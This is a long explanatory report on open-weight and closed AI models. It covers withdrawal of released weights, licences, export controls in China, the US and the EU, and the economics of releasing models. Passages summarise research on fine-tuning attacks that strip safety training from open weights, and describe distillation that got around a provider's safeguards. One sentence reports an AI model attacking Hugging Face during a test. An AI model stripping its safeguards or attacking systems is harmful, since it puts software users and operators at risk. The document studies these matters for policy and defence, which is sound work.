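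Followers can turn to whichever provider protects its models least. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because of the safeguards, then moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American lab's leading model. Account bans don't always cut off access either. After Anthropic banned one group of accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

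A provider cannot recall answers that a follower has saved, but those answers lose value as better models are released. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A follower that wants to keep learning from the best closed model needs continued access, which the provider can refuse. Moonshot cannot cut off followers from Kimi K3 in this way, because anyone who has saved the weights can generate training examples on their own machines.

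## Can a developer take back what it has published or released?

A developer cannot take back files or papers that other people have already copied. It can attach licence conditions when it releases a model, and some of these bind large companies, but users of that version generally keep the terms they started with. Developers do control what they release next. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba have released the weights of some models and withheld those of others, and the leading laboratories now publish less about their methods than they once did.

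### Files that people have already copied

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it offered only to approved researchers and officials. On 3 March the weights leaked to the public. Meta first tried to get the copies taken down, but on 18 July it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, as Björkegren recounts in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026).

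In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day, saying they had forgotten a toxicity test the company required. The largest version had 141 billion parameters, or 282 gigabytes at two bytes each, which takes about 38 minutes to download over a one-gigabit connection. People who already had the files posted them again on Hugging Face, and hosting companies sold access to the model. They didn't need Microsoft's permission, because the researchers had released the largest version under the Apache licence, which allows redistribution.

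The start-up Runway deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, almost two years after releasing it there, and gave no public explanation. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working until their users pointed them to one of the many copies.

Deleting a model's files inconveniences casual users, and deleting them very quickly could do more. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection, so Moonshot could have stopped most home users by withdrawing the files within the first hour or two. A data centre with a connection ten times as fast would already have finished. Developers also rarely discover a reason to withdraw a model that quickly.

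A developer that releases weights can also no longer repair them for everyone. The provider of a hosted model can fix a flaw for all its users at once, but a fix to an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, and add that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are out. Zhipu wrote the framework jointly with Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise.

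### Can weights resist tampering or expire?

Researchers have tried to build limits into the weights themselves, but anyone who holds the weights can retrain them. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues simulated this attack during training. They repeatedly fine-tuned a copy of the model on harmful material, then adjusted the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would have less effect, while preserving the model's ordinary skills. They reported that the safeguards remained effective after hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning.

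Other researchers soon found that such defences were fragile. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi and colleagues broke them with small changes to the attack, sometimes just by shuffling the attacker's training data. A defence trained against one set of attacks may fail against another, and an attacker with the weights can keep trying in private.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start has worked better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier defences had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. The method also works best when a developer can separate dangerous skills from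 useful ones, which is harder for hacking than for biology because hacking draws on ordinary programming.

These defences limit what a developer gives away, but they don't let it withdraw anything later. Requiring a key or an expiry check doesn't solve this, because users who run the model on their own machine must at some point have the working weights in memory, and they can save a copy without the check. Secure chips can hide the weights from users, but then users can't freely inspect or retrain the model, so it is no longer open-weight in the usual sense. As of June 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) still listed the inability to withdraw access among the distinctive properties of open weights.

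### What licences hold back

Neither the MIT licence nor Apache 2.0 lets a developer cancel others' permission to use a model just because it has changed its mind. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses, lets anyone run, change, sell and redistribute the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0, which Alibaba uses for its open Qwen models, also grants rights to the relevant patents and makes the copyright permission perpetual and irrevocable. Users lose the patent rights if they sue someone for patent infringement over the licensed work.

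Several major releases add their own conditions. Lambert compared them in October 2026, and *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, describes Zhipu's terms in more detail.

| Models | Who faces an extra condition | The condition |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2 (MIT) | Nobody | None beyond keeping the notice |
| Open Qwen models, gpt-oss, Gemma 4 (Apache 2.0) | Nobody | None beyond notices and the patent rule |
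| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million in any 12 months | A separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use |
| Muse Spark Open | Companies that sell access to models, above a $20 million revenue threshold | A separate agreement with Meta |
| GLM-5.3 | Companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months | A security review by Zhipu before any commercial use |
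| Gemma 1 to 3 | All users | Google's use policy, with a right for Google to restrict use remotely |

Moonshot's and Zhipu's thresholds count the revenue of the whole corporate group, not just what it earns from the model. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, points out that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds Moonshot's $20 million threshold, so nearly all of them need a deal with Moonshot to offer Kimi K3. Zhipu's threshold affects only the largest technology companies. Zhipu decides what its review covers, but the condition exempts companies that build GLM-5.3 into a product for end users or pass requests to someone else's copy.

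Kimi K3's size makes Moonshot's condition more valuable. Few customers can run the model themselves, so most will use it through cloud companies, which are easy to find and have a lot to lose in a lawsuit. According to Outlook Business, an Indian magazine, Moonshot has sought revenue-sharing deals with large American cloud companies and has reportedly signed some with smaller platforms. When the weights came out, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, most at the same price as Moonshot's own service.

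Licences do much less to stop users who hide or whom the developer can't effectively sue. Meta's licence prohibited military use of Llama, yet Chinese researchers allegedly adapted it for military purposes. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites this case as evidence that developers often can't enforce their terms. Google's right to restrict Gemma remotely is similarly hard to enforce. Google can close an account on its own cloud service, but it has no connection to weights stored on someone else's disk, so it would have to find the user and go to court.

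### What courts have tested

Lambert notes that much of this remains untested in court. The closest precedents come from ordinary software. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that a company that ignored an open-source licence's conditions could be liable for copyright infringement as well as breach of contract. This matters because copyright binds everyone who copies a work, while a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it.

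That rule may not apply to weights, because copyright usually protects human creative work and an algorithm sets a model's weights. If courts decide that copyright does not protect weights, a developer may have to rely on contract. Someone who received the files from a third party could then argue that they never accepted the terms. A company that downloaded the model from the developer's own page and clicked to accept the terms would find that harder to argue.

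In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of the photographs used in training. That ruling concerns the rights of people whose work was used to train a model, and does little to settle whether a developer can enforce its own conditions on the model's users.

In practice, developers change their terms from one version to the next. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required very large businesses to display the model's name, and the K3 licence added the agreement for hosts a year later. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, then added the security review for GLM-5.3. Google instead loosened its terms by releasing Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Anyone who dislikes the new terms on Kimi or GLM can keep using the older version, though it is a weaker model.

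### How OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba changed course

When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world. It released GPT-1's code and weights in 2018, then released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it was concerned about misuse. In 2020 it described GPT-3 in a detailed paper but kept the weights private. GPT-4's technical report, from March 2023, omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as reasons. Björkegren notes that some observers were sceptical about the safety argument, because the secrecy began when the models became commercially useful.

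On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had first tested how dangerous the larger one could become if someone fine-tuned it for misuse. Zhang reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about as well, so withholding gpt-oss would have done little to keep such knowledge from people who could already download those models. Every strong open release likewise weakens the safety case for withholding the next model of similar ability.

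Meta went from open to closed and partly back within seven months. It had released weights for each generation of Llama from 2023 to 2025, but on 8 April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without them. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it Meta's first AI model without open weights. Fortune (2026) reported that at launch it was mainly an in-house tool powering Meta's own assistant.

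Meta resumed open-weight releases on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse and released under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, 2026). When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September, it would not say whether it would release the weights, Constantin reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows that this was the previous version, 1.2. Meta plans to keep its more advanced Muse Wonder closed, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

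One company's decision can noticeably change what followers can get. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Muse Spark Open and a new model from the American start-up Reflection roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open-weight models. Without those two, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

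Alibaba has released the weights of some models while keeping others closed. In January 2025 it offered Qwen2.5-Max only as a hosted service. It released weights for the Qwen3 family that April, but in September it withheld those of a larger model, Qwen3-Max. In February 2026 it released weights again with Qwen3.5. This lets Alibaba attract developers with models they can adapt, while customers who want the largest model have to pay for access.

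Developers can also delay a release instead of cancelling it. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 18 August 2026 but held back the weights until 25 August because of the model's hacking skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. A short delay gives defenders time to patch software, but Zhipu gives up control over who can use the model once it posts the weights.

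### The decline of publication

Laboratories can't take back a method that competitors have already read about, but they can stop publishing new ones. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its approval process and introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. That is longer than the time between OpenAI's announcement of o1 and DeepSeek's release of R1, so followers who wait for such a paper may learn about the method after a competitor has worked it out independently.

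The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing, models and the effects of their products. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025. The researchers revised their questions for the 2025 edition, so the fall doesn't precisely measure a change in behaviour. In that edition, IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. Meta was still releasing weights that year, but its score fell from 60 to 31.

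On 22 November 2026, OpenAI made an unusual disclosure in a post titled *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It published a record of its pretraining loss, measured by how well its base models predicted OpenAI's own code. From these data, METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it had from 2022 through 2025. Competitors can learn from this that much faster progress in pretraining is possible, just as they learned from o1's charts that reinforcement learning worked. But the loss curve alone gives them no architecture, data mixture or training settings to copy.

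### Why developers open models and why they close them

A company can profit from giving a model away if this leads people to buy something else it sells. Economists call two products complements when demand for one rises as the other gets cheaper. Nvidia sells chips and Amazon sells cloud computing, so both can profit when free models encourage people to use more computing. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and can use cheaper AI throughout its own services. A free model of equal quality would compete with the main product of a company like Anthropic, which mainly sells access to its models.

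Openness has other benefits. Researchers often prefer employers that let them publish. Outside programmers find bugs, write supporting software and adapt the model to new hardware, which makes it easier for others to adopt. Fortune (2026) observes that Llama gave Meta influence over the wider industry even while its rivals earned more by selling access. It also reports that Mark Zuckerberg presented Meta's return to open weights in August as part of a contest with Chinese developers.

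The main commercial cost is lost revenue, since other companies can sell the same model without paying for its training. How much a developer loses depends on the model's age. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked sales on OpenRouter, where customers can switch models by changing one line of text. It counted a version as frontier if its abilities put it in the top tenth of those available when it appeared. The median frontier version lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and three quarters within 20. After a year it kept about 4 per cent of its initial share.

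A developer that waits six months before releasing weights therefore gives up much less of the market than one that releases them at once. This may be one reason Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 only after launching 1.3. But an old version can still bring in money. OpenRouter's total revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale after a year earned almost as much as before, despite its much smaller share. OpenRouter's customers also switch models more readily than large companies do, so an older model probably keeps its business customers longer.

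Zhang and colleagues also estimate how quickly a developer's underlying ability, which carries over from one version to the next, loses value. They put the annual rate at 0.5 to 0.7 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 3.2 for an individual version. At that rate, the underlying ability keeps 50 to 61 per cent of its value after a year (e^−0.7 to e^−0.5). That ability includes staff skills and data as well as methods that a paper could describe. Still, the estimate suggests why a company might release weights but say little about how it made them, since the weights will soon be worth little while the methods will help to build several more models.

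A model by Xu and colleagues, in *Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), shows why similar companies can have different incentives. In the model, an established developer decides how open to be, a second company builds products on its model, and a new competitor learns from whatever the developer discloses. Openness helps the competitor, but it also helps the product company attract users, whose data make later adaptation cheaper. The developer opens more when this data effect is either weak or very strong. When the effect is moderate, the developer discloses less to slow the competitor's learning. Because the setting is simple, with three companies and two periods, the model is better at explaining mixed strategies than at predicting what a particular company will do.

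Investors also seem to distinguish between open and closed releases. Björkegren studied 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025 and found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open one. Investors may expect open and closed models to spread the gains from AI differently. But the sample is small, and other news could have moved yields on the same dates.

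Misuse is the other main reason to stay closed, since nobody can monitor a model that runs on a stranger's machine. Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight developers should act at lower levels of dangerous capability than closed developers, because they can't rely on controls after release. Following this logic, Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing the weights, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The research on tampering suggests that determined users can probably remove that training.

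### Bostrom's argument about the leader's margin

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that in the short and medium term, openness mostly spreads existing technology faster, which is usually good for society. But in the longer term, as AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, the size of the leader's lead starts to matter. A developer that is six months ahead can spend up to six months making its system safe without being overtaken. If open publication cuts that lead to one month, any longer pause lets a competitor that may be less careful overtake it.

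Bostrom also saw a strong argument for openness, because it makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. He distinguished between kinds of openness and looked favourably on sharing safety techniques and information about a developer's goals. Sharing these lets outsiders help with safety and check the developer's plans, while revealing less about what makes its systems powerful.

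Later experience partly supports this argument, since followers did use published methods and weights to narrow the gap. But R1's arrival four months after o1 showed that secrecy preserves less of a leader's advantage than the simple version of the argument suggests. The time gained by closing a model also helps safety only if the leader spends it on safety, and the leader could just as easily use it to extend its lead.

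### How a frozen release ages

Suppose every developer stopped releasing weights tomorrow. Everyone could keep the existing models, but closed ones would continue to improve. The average gap for early 2026 was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in the Epoch AI figures that Mozilla also uses. If the frontier rises by about 14 points a year and open models stand still, the gap after t years is

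gap = 8 + 14t

| Time since the last open release | Gap in index points |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 6 months | 15 |
| 1 year | 22 |
| 2 years | 36 |

The gap nearly doubles in the first six months. After a year, it is slightly larger than the 19.8 points the closed frontier gained from January 2025 to July 2026. The initial gap matters less as time passes. Kimi K3 was only 5.2 points behind when its weights came out, but on the same trend it would be 19.2 points behind a year later. These figures may be too low, because Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the newest closed models had improved faster than the earlier trend.

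The formula assumes that nobody improves the frozen model, but outsiders could continue its post-training, connect it to better software and supply recent information in the prompt. The gap would then grow more slowly for some time, though the base model would stay the same.

A model can fall far behind the frontier and remain just as useful for a particular job. In the OpenRouter data, the median frontier version's share of programming tokens halved in about nine weeks. Its share of role-play tokens took seven months to halve, and its share of translation tokens did not decline. A company that translates documents could therefore use a frozen model for years, while one that sells a programming assistant would soon feel pressure to switch.

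Downloaded weights may remain usable longer than a closed model released at the same time, since developers on OpenRouter stopped serving their model versions after a median of 16 months.

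## Can governments stop open releases?

A government can forbid developers under its jurisdiction from posting a new model's weights. Once the weights are public, it can only make copies harder to find and riskier for businesses to use. As of early December 2026, neither China nor the United States had a general ban on open-weight releases. But China, whose companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, has proposed requiring licences for the largest ones and already requires companies to register some releases.

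### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued an announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), that combines a draft list of export controls with a registration duty that took effect the same day.

The ministries propose to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The public had until 15 November to comment. The catalogue has two parts, as CSET notes in *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), its translation of the previous edition. The first part lists technologies that nobody may export, and the second lists those that need a licence. Under China's general rules on technology exports, a company applies once before it negotiates with a foreign customer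 and again after it signs a contract. Officials have up to 30 working days for the first decision and 15 for the second.

China has used the catalogue before to influence a major AI deal. In August 2020, while the American government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added the technology behind personalised recommendations to the catalogue. ByteDance then needed Beijing's approval to sell TikTok's algorithm.

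The registration duty applies until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it exports any technology on the draft list, even if it had begun the export before 16 October. The duty covers three main cases:

- selling a technology to a foreign owner;
- licensing a Chinese technology for use abroad;
- a change that puts the technology's owner under foreign control.

The third case matters for start-ups that attract foreign buyers. In April 2026 China's planning agency demanded the cancellation of Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus, according to a headline in Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

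Companies register on a ministry website, giving the recipient, the destination, and the technology's intended use and expected value. This process suits a contract with one customer better than an open release, which has no particular recipient and usually no price. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) stresses that registration is not a licence. Officials learn what a company is about to export, but the announcement doesn't require the company to wait for their approval.

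### How the draft came about

Chinese officials had been discussing controls with Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and other companies since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Officials also considered making it an offence under the 2015 National Security Law to steal or leak Chinese model technology, according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026), which cited Reuters.

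FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, describes a conflict between China's policy of spreading its models widely and the dangers of the more advanced ones. Hacking was one of the main worries in the talks, which followed an American order in June that restricted two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities.

Beijing also had reasons to avoid strict controls on open releases. In July *Science and Technology Daily*, a state newspaper, celebrated Kimi K3 as the largest open model in the world. Companies warned regulators against tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The October draft is much milder than the strictest option because it would let companies keep releasing even their largest models.

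### Which models the draft would restrict

A large model would count as restricted if it met any one of three tests, which Token Runner takes from the draft's annex:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The compute test would cover few current open-weight models. A model with 55 billion active parameters, like Amazon's Ergo, takes 6 × 55 billion FLOP per training token. It would reach the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP only after about 300 trillion tokens, roughly 20 times the amount of text that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Pretraining V3 took about a thirtieth of the limit.

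The parameter test is easier to meet because it counts every weight, including those the model doesn't use for a given token. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the limit by 40 per cent. A developer could stay below the limit by building a smaller model, such as Zhipu's GLM-5.4.

The ranking test would catch a small model that performs very well. It also adjusts as the field advances, whereas models will eventually exceed any fixed threshold. But it makes a model's legal status depend on what competitors release and which leaderboards officials consult. A model could rank eleventh when its developer starts preparing a release and tenth on the day it is released.

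The draft would also restrict some of what companies need to build models and agents. The annex lists AI chip designs at 14 nanometres or below and the technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. It also covers agent systems that can divide a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and use at least 200 tools.

Some of the prohibited items, such as AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, could matter more for open models than the size limit does. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would be restricted. A strong general-purpose programming model can do some of both. If officials applied the prohibition to such a model, its developer could not release it at all, whatever its size. The ministries probably have specialised tools in mind,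 but the final wording will determine how much discretion officials have.

Another prohibited item covers models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service. Core data is the most tightly protected class under China's 2021 Data Security Law and includes data related to national security and the most important parts of the economy. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a model was trained on core data.

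### Open releases, hosted access and private copies

The draft's effect depends heavily on how a model reaches people abroad. MOFCOM's spokesperson said on the day of the announcement that the question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

| How the model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Outside the controls on model exports |
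| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls on model exports |
| As weights or papers that are already public | Outside the controls |
| As a new open release of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible where the risk is manageable |
| On other servers abroad, such as a customer's | Ordinary licence |

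An automatic licence is supposed to let a company export almost as soon as it files the paperwork. The spokesperson said the aim was to support open-source AI, and promised extra help for exports within the World AI Cooperation Organization. So followers in member countries may get easier access than those elsewhere.

Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) also reports that the ministry said companies could still freely export the vast majority of AI technologies.

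Under these rules, if a closed Alibaba model met one of the three tests, the company would need an ordinary licence to install a single copy on a foreign bank's servers, but it could get an automatic one to post the same weights for the whole world. This makes little sense if Beijing's aim is to keep dangerous skills from foreigners, but more sense if it wants to encourage open releases while keeping track of private deals.

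An automatic licence still gives the government a point at which to intervene. Today a Chinese developer can post weights without a licence. Under the draft it would have to apply first, and officials could later make approval slower or conditional without creating a new system. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is showing it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so.

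### How companies have released models since October

*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October, within a week of the announcement, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The next day, MiniMax confirmed in a statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered some of its models.

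Moonshot posted the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July, before the 16 October announcement, so they count as already public even though K3 exceeds the parameter limit. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came after the announcement, is K3 with further post-training, but its weights were new, so posting them under a licence that people abroad could use appears to fall under the registration duty.

The weights came out on 4 November as promised, 19 days after the announcement. It is unclear whether Moonshot registered the release, but if it did, registration caused no visible delay. The timing is weak evidence of how quickly officials would issue automatic licences, because the licensing system was still a proposal.

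Token Runner found neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue on the ministry's pages on 28 October, and there were no reports of a final version by early December. Registration therefore appears to be the only part of the announcement in force. The ministries could still change the thresholds or the terms for open releases.

### How American export law treats published weights

The US Commerce Department controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. Cremean (2026) argues in *AI Export Controls* that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department control commercial AI, and notes that open-source software complicates the task.

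However, the department's regulations have long generally excluded published information and software, that is, material made available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. An American company that posts weights on a public website therefore needs no export licence, even though people in China can download them. If it instead emailed the files privately to a Chinese company, the exclusion would not apply.

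Some open-weight licences, such as Meta's for Muse Spark Open, may not fully fit this definition. The department could argue that the separate agreement for large hosts restricts further distribution, though anyone can still download the files.

Officials could also narrow the exclusion, as they have done for guns. Since 2020 the regulations have covered certain computer files for making firearms even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for weights would probably be challenged in court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People can't read a model's weights the way they read code, so judges might treat them differently.

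The US government has considered controlling open weights several times but so far has not done so. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule also applied to models that foreign developers trained on American chips. It exempted open models because officials thought their economic and social benefits outweighed the threats, according to a summary by Caixin Global (2025). A developer could therefore avoid the licence requirement by releasing the weights to everyone. China's draft would come close to allowing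 the same. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. Its *AI Action Plan* that July encouraged developers to release open models.

In August 2026 the administration decided to exempt American open-weight models from government testing before release. Later reports pointed to a change in this policy, so developers can't assume the exemption will cover their next models. Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because no one can take back the weights after release. But tests of American models don't affect what Chinese developers release.

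### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had gone on sale three days earlier. Anthropic withdrew both models. The department later revoked the order, and the models returned on 1 July after 19 days. A 6 July trade bulletin from the city of Shenzhen recorded the revocation.

The department had generally treated the use of software over the internet as a service, not an export. The June order went further by restricting people who would never receive the weights. China's draft, by contrast, regulates the movement of the model itself and leaves hosted access alone.

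The order worked at once because Anthropic ran the models and could switch them off. If Anthropic had released the weights, thousands of people could have saved copies in the three days before the order.

Foreign customers learned from the order that they could lose access to a leading American model overnight, for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. That gives them a reason to keep a downloadable model in reserve, even a weaker one, so the order may also have helped open-weight developers.

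### Banning other countries' models

Governments can also try to keep foreign models out. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Kimi K3's release in July set off a debate in Silicon Valley over whether to ban Chinese open models. That month, the Treasury Secretary threatened Moonshot with sanctions over alleged distillation.

An American ban, like a licence condition, would affect companies much more than individuals. It would work fairly well against K3, which most customers use through cloud companies, and much less well against a small Qwen model, which someone can keep on a laptop.

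Governments would also find it hard to define what counts as a Chinese model. Some American models, such as Inkling, learned partly from Chinese ones, and thousands of developers have adapted Qwen. A rule limited to the original files would miss these derived models, but extending it to all of them would make it apply to many American products.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act doesn't forbid open releases. It requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they built them, but exempts them from most of this work if they release the model under a free and open-source licence. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of China's proposed limit. Providers of these models must assess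 and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the weights are public.

According to the European Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't count as free and open-source if it requires some commercial users to obtain separate permission. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Muse Spark Open would therefore probably not qualify for the lighter treatment. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models and demand that they withdraw or recall a model. A recall could end official distribution in the EU but would not remove copies on private disks.

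### The case for controls

A developer can't recall a mistaken release, so supporters of controls argue that a government should be able to review releases beforehand when the possible harm is large.

They add that developers don't bear all the harm from a bad release. Moonshot or Meta gains customers and reputation from releasing a strong model, while the victims of an attack that uses it could be anywhere. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore release too much, as a factory pollutes too much when it doesn't pay for the damage. Liability law could correct this in principle, but a victim would struggle to prove which model an attacker had used.

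Epoch AI's October 2026 results suggest that downloadable models match the hacking skills of the best closed models after a little over half a year. Defenders have to find and patch the most serious flaws within that period, and hospitals, utilities and small firms are often slow to install patches. A government that delayed open releases by another six months would roughly double the time available.

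Governments can also stop a new release much more easily than they could stop software that one programmer can write at home. Only a few dozen companies can train a model near the frontier, and all of them have offices, bank accounts and large numbers of chips.

In the 1990s the US government required licences to export strong encryption software. Supporters of the program PGP printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. The government relaxed most of these controls in 2000. Encryption was hard to contain partly because its methods were public and a small team could write its own version. By contrast, training a model like Kimi K3 takes thousands of chips, so a government that stops its release keeps most people from having such a model until someone else releases an equivalent.

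### The case against them

Opponents ask how much danger a release adds to what already exists, which researchers call its marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to estimate it. An analyst specifies a threat and works out how serious it would be without open models, given existing defences, then looks for evidence that open models make it worse and asks how easily defenders could adapt. Most of the earlier misuse studies they reviewed had skipped some of these steps, so there was too little evidence to establish the marginal risk.

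Their method can also justify a restriction. If an open model would give many people a dangerous skill that they could not get from search engines, earlier open models or hosted ones, its marginal risk is high. The result depends on which skill the analyst measures. RANE described Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. On CAISI's test of turning flaws into working attacks, however, GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview. A regulator who looked only at finding flaws would overestimate how close the two models were.

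Open models also help defenders. Caixin reported in July 2026 that after an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face during a test, an open Zhipu model helped repair the flaws. Hospitals and banks can use open models to search their own code for weaknesses without sending it to an outside company. Attackers may still gain more in the short run, since they need only one working flaw while defenders have to fix them all.

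Governments seem to find competition the most persuasive argument against stopping open releases. If China stopped its companies from releasing models, developers abroad would build on American ones, and Chinese companies would lose influence over the tools and standards that others adopt. American officials have the same worry about Chinese models.

A ban by one country might achieve little, judging by figures from early December. If China had blocked the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro and every other Chinese model better than Amazon's Ergo, followers could have used Ergo and been 177 days behind the closed frontier instead of 93. The added delay would probably have grown over time, because American developers also draw on Chinese methods and data.

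A joint ban by China and the United States would have a much larger effect, at least at first. French and South Korean companies could keep releasing models, but theirs are weaker, and Beijing and Washington control or influence the supply of most advanced chips. Each government would have to trust the other not to quietly exempt its own companies. They would also have to agree on which models to stop, and the three thresholds in China's draft show how hard it is to define a dangerous model by its size or rank.

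## How does dependence on foreign chips limit Chinese developers?

Chinese developers can read foreign papers and download foreign weights, but they still need chips to train their own models. They rely mainly on Nvidia chips for their largest training runs. American rules stop them from importing these chips, so they rent them in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for much of this renting. This will probably slow Chinese releases, though most of the evidence so far is forecasts.

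### Who makes an AI chip

No country makes the most advanced AI chips by itself. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and pays TSMC, in Taiwan, to make them. TSMC prints the circuits with machines from the Dutch company ASML and packages the processor with memory that comes mostly from South Korea.

| Step | Leading suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD (United States) | Huawei, Cambricon and others design their own AI chips |
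| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC makes advanced chips with older machines |
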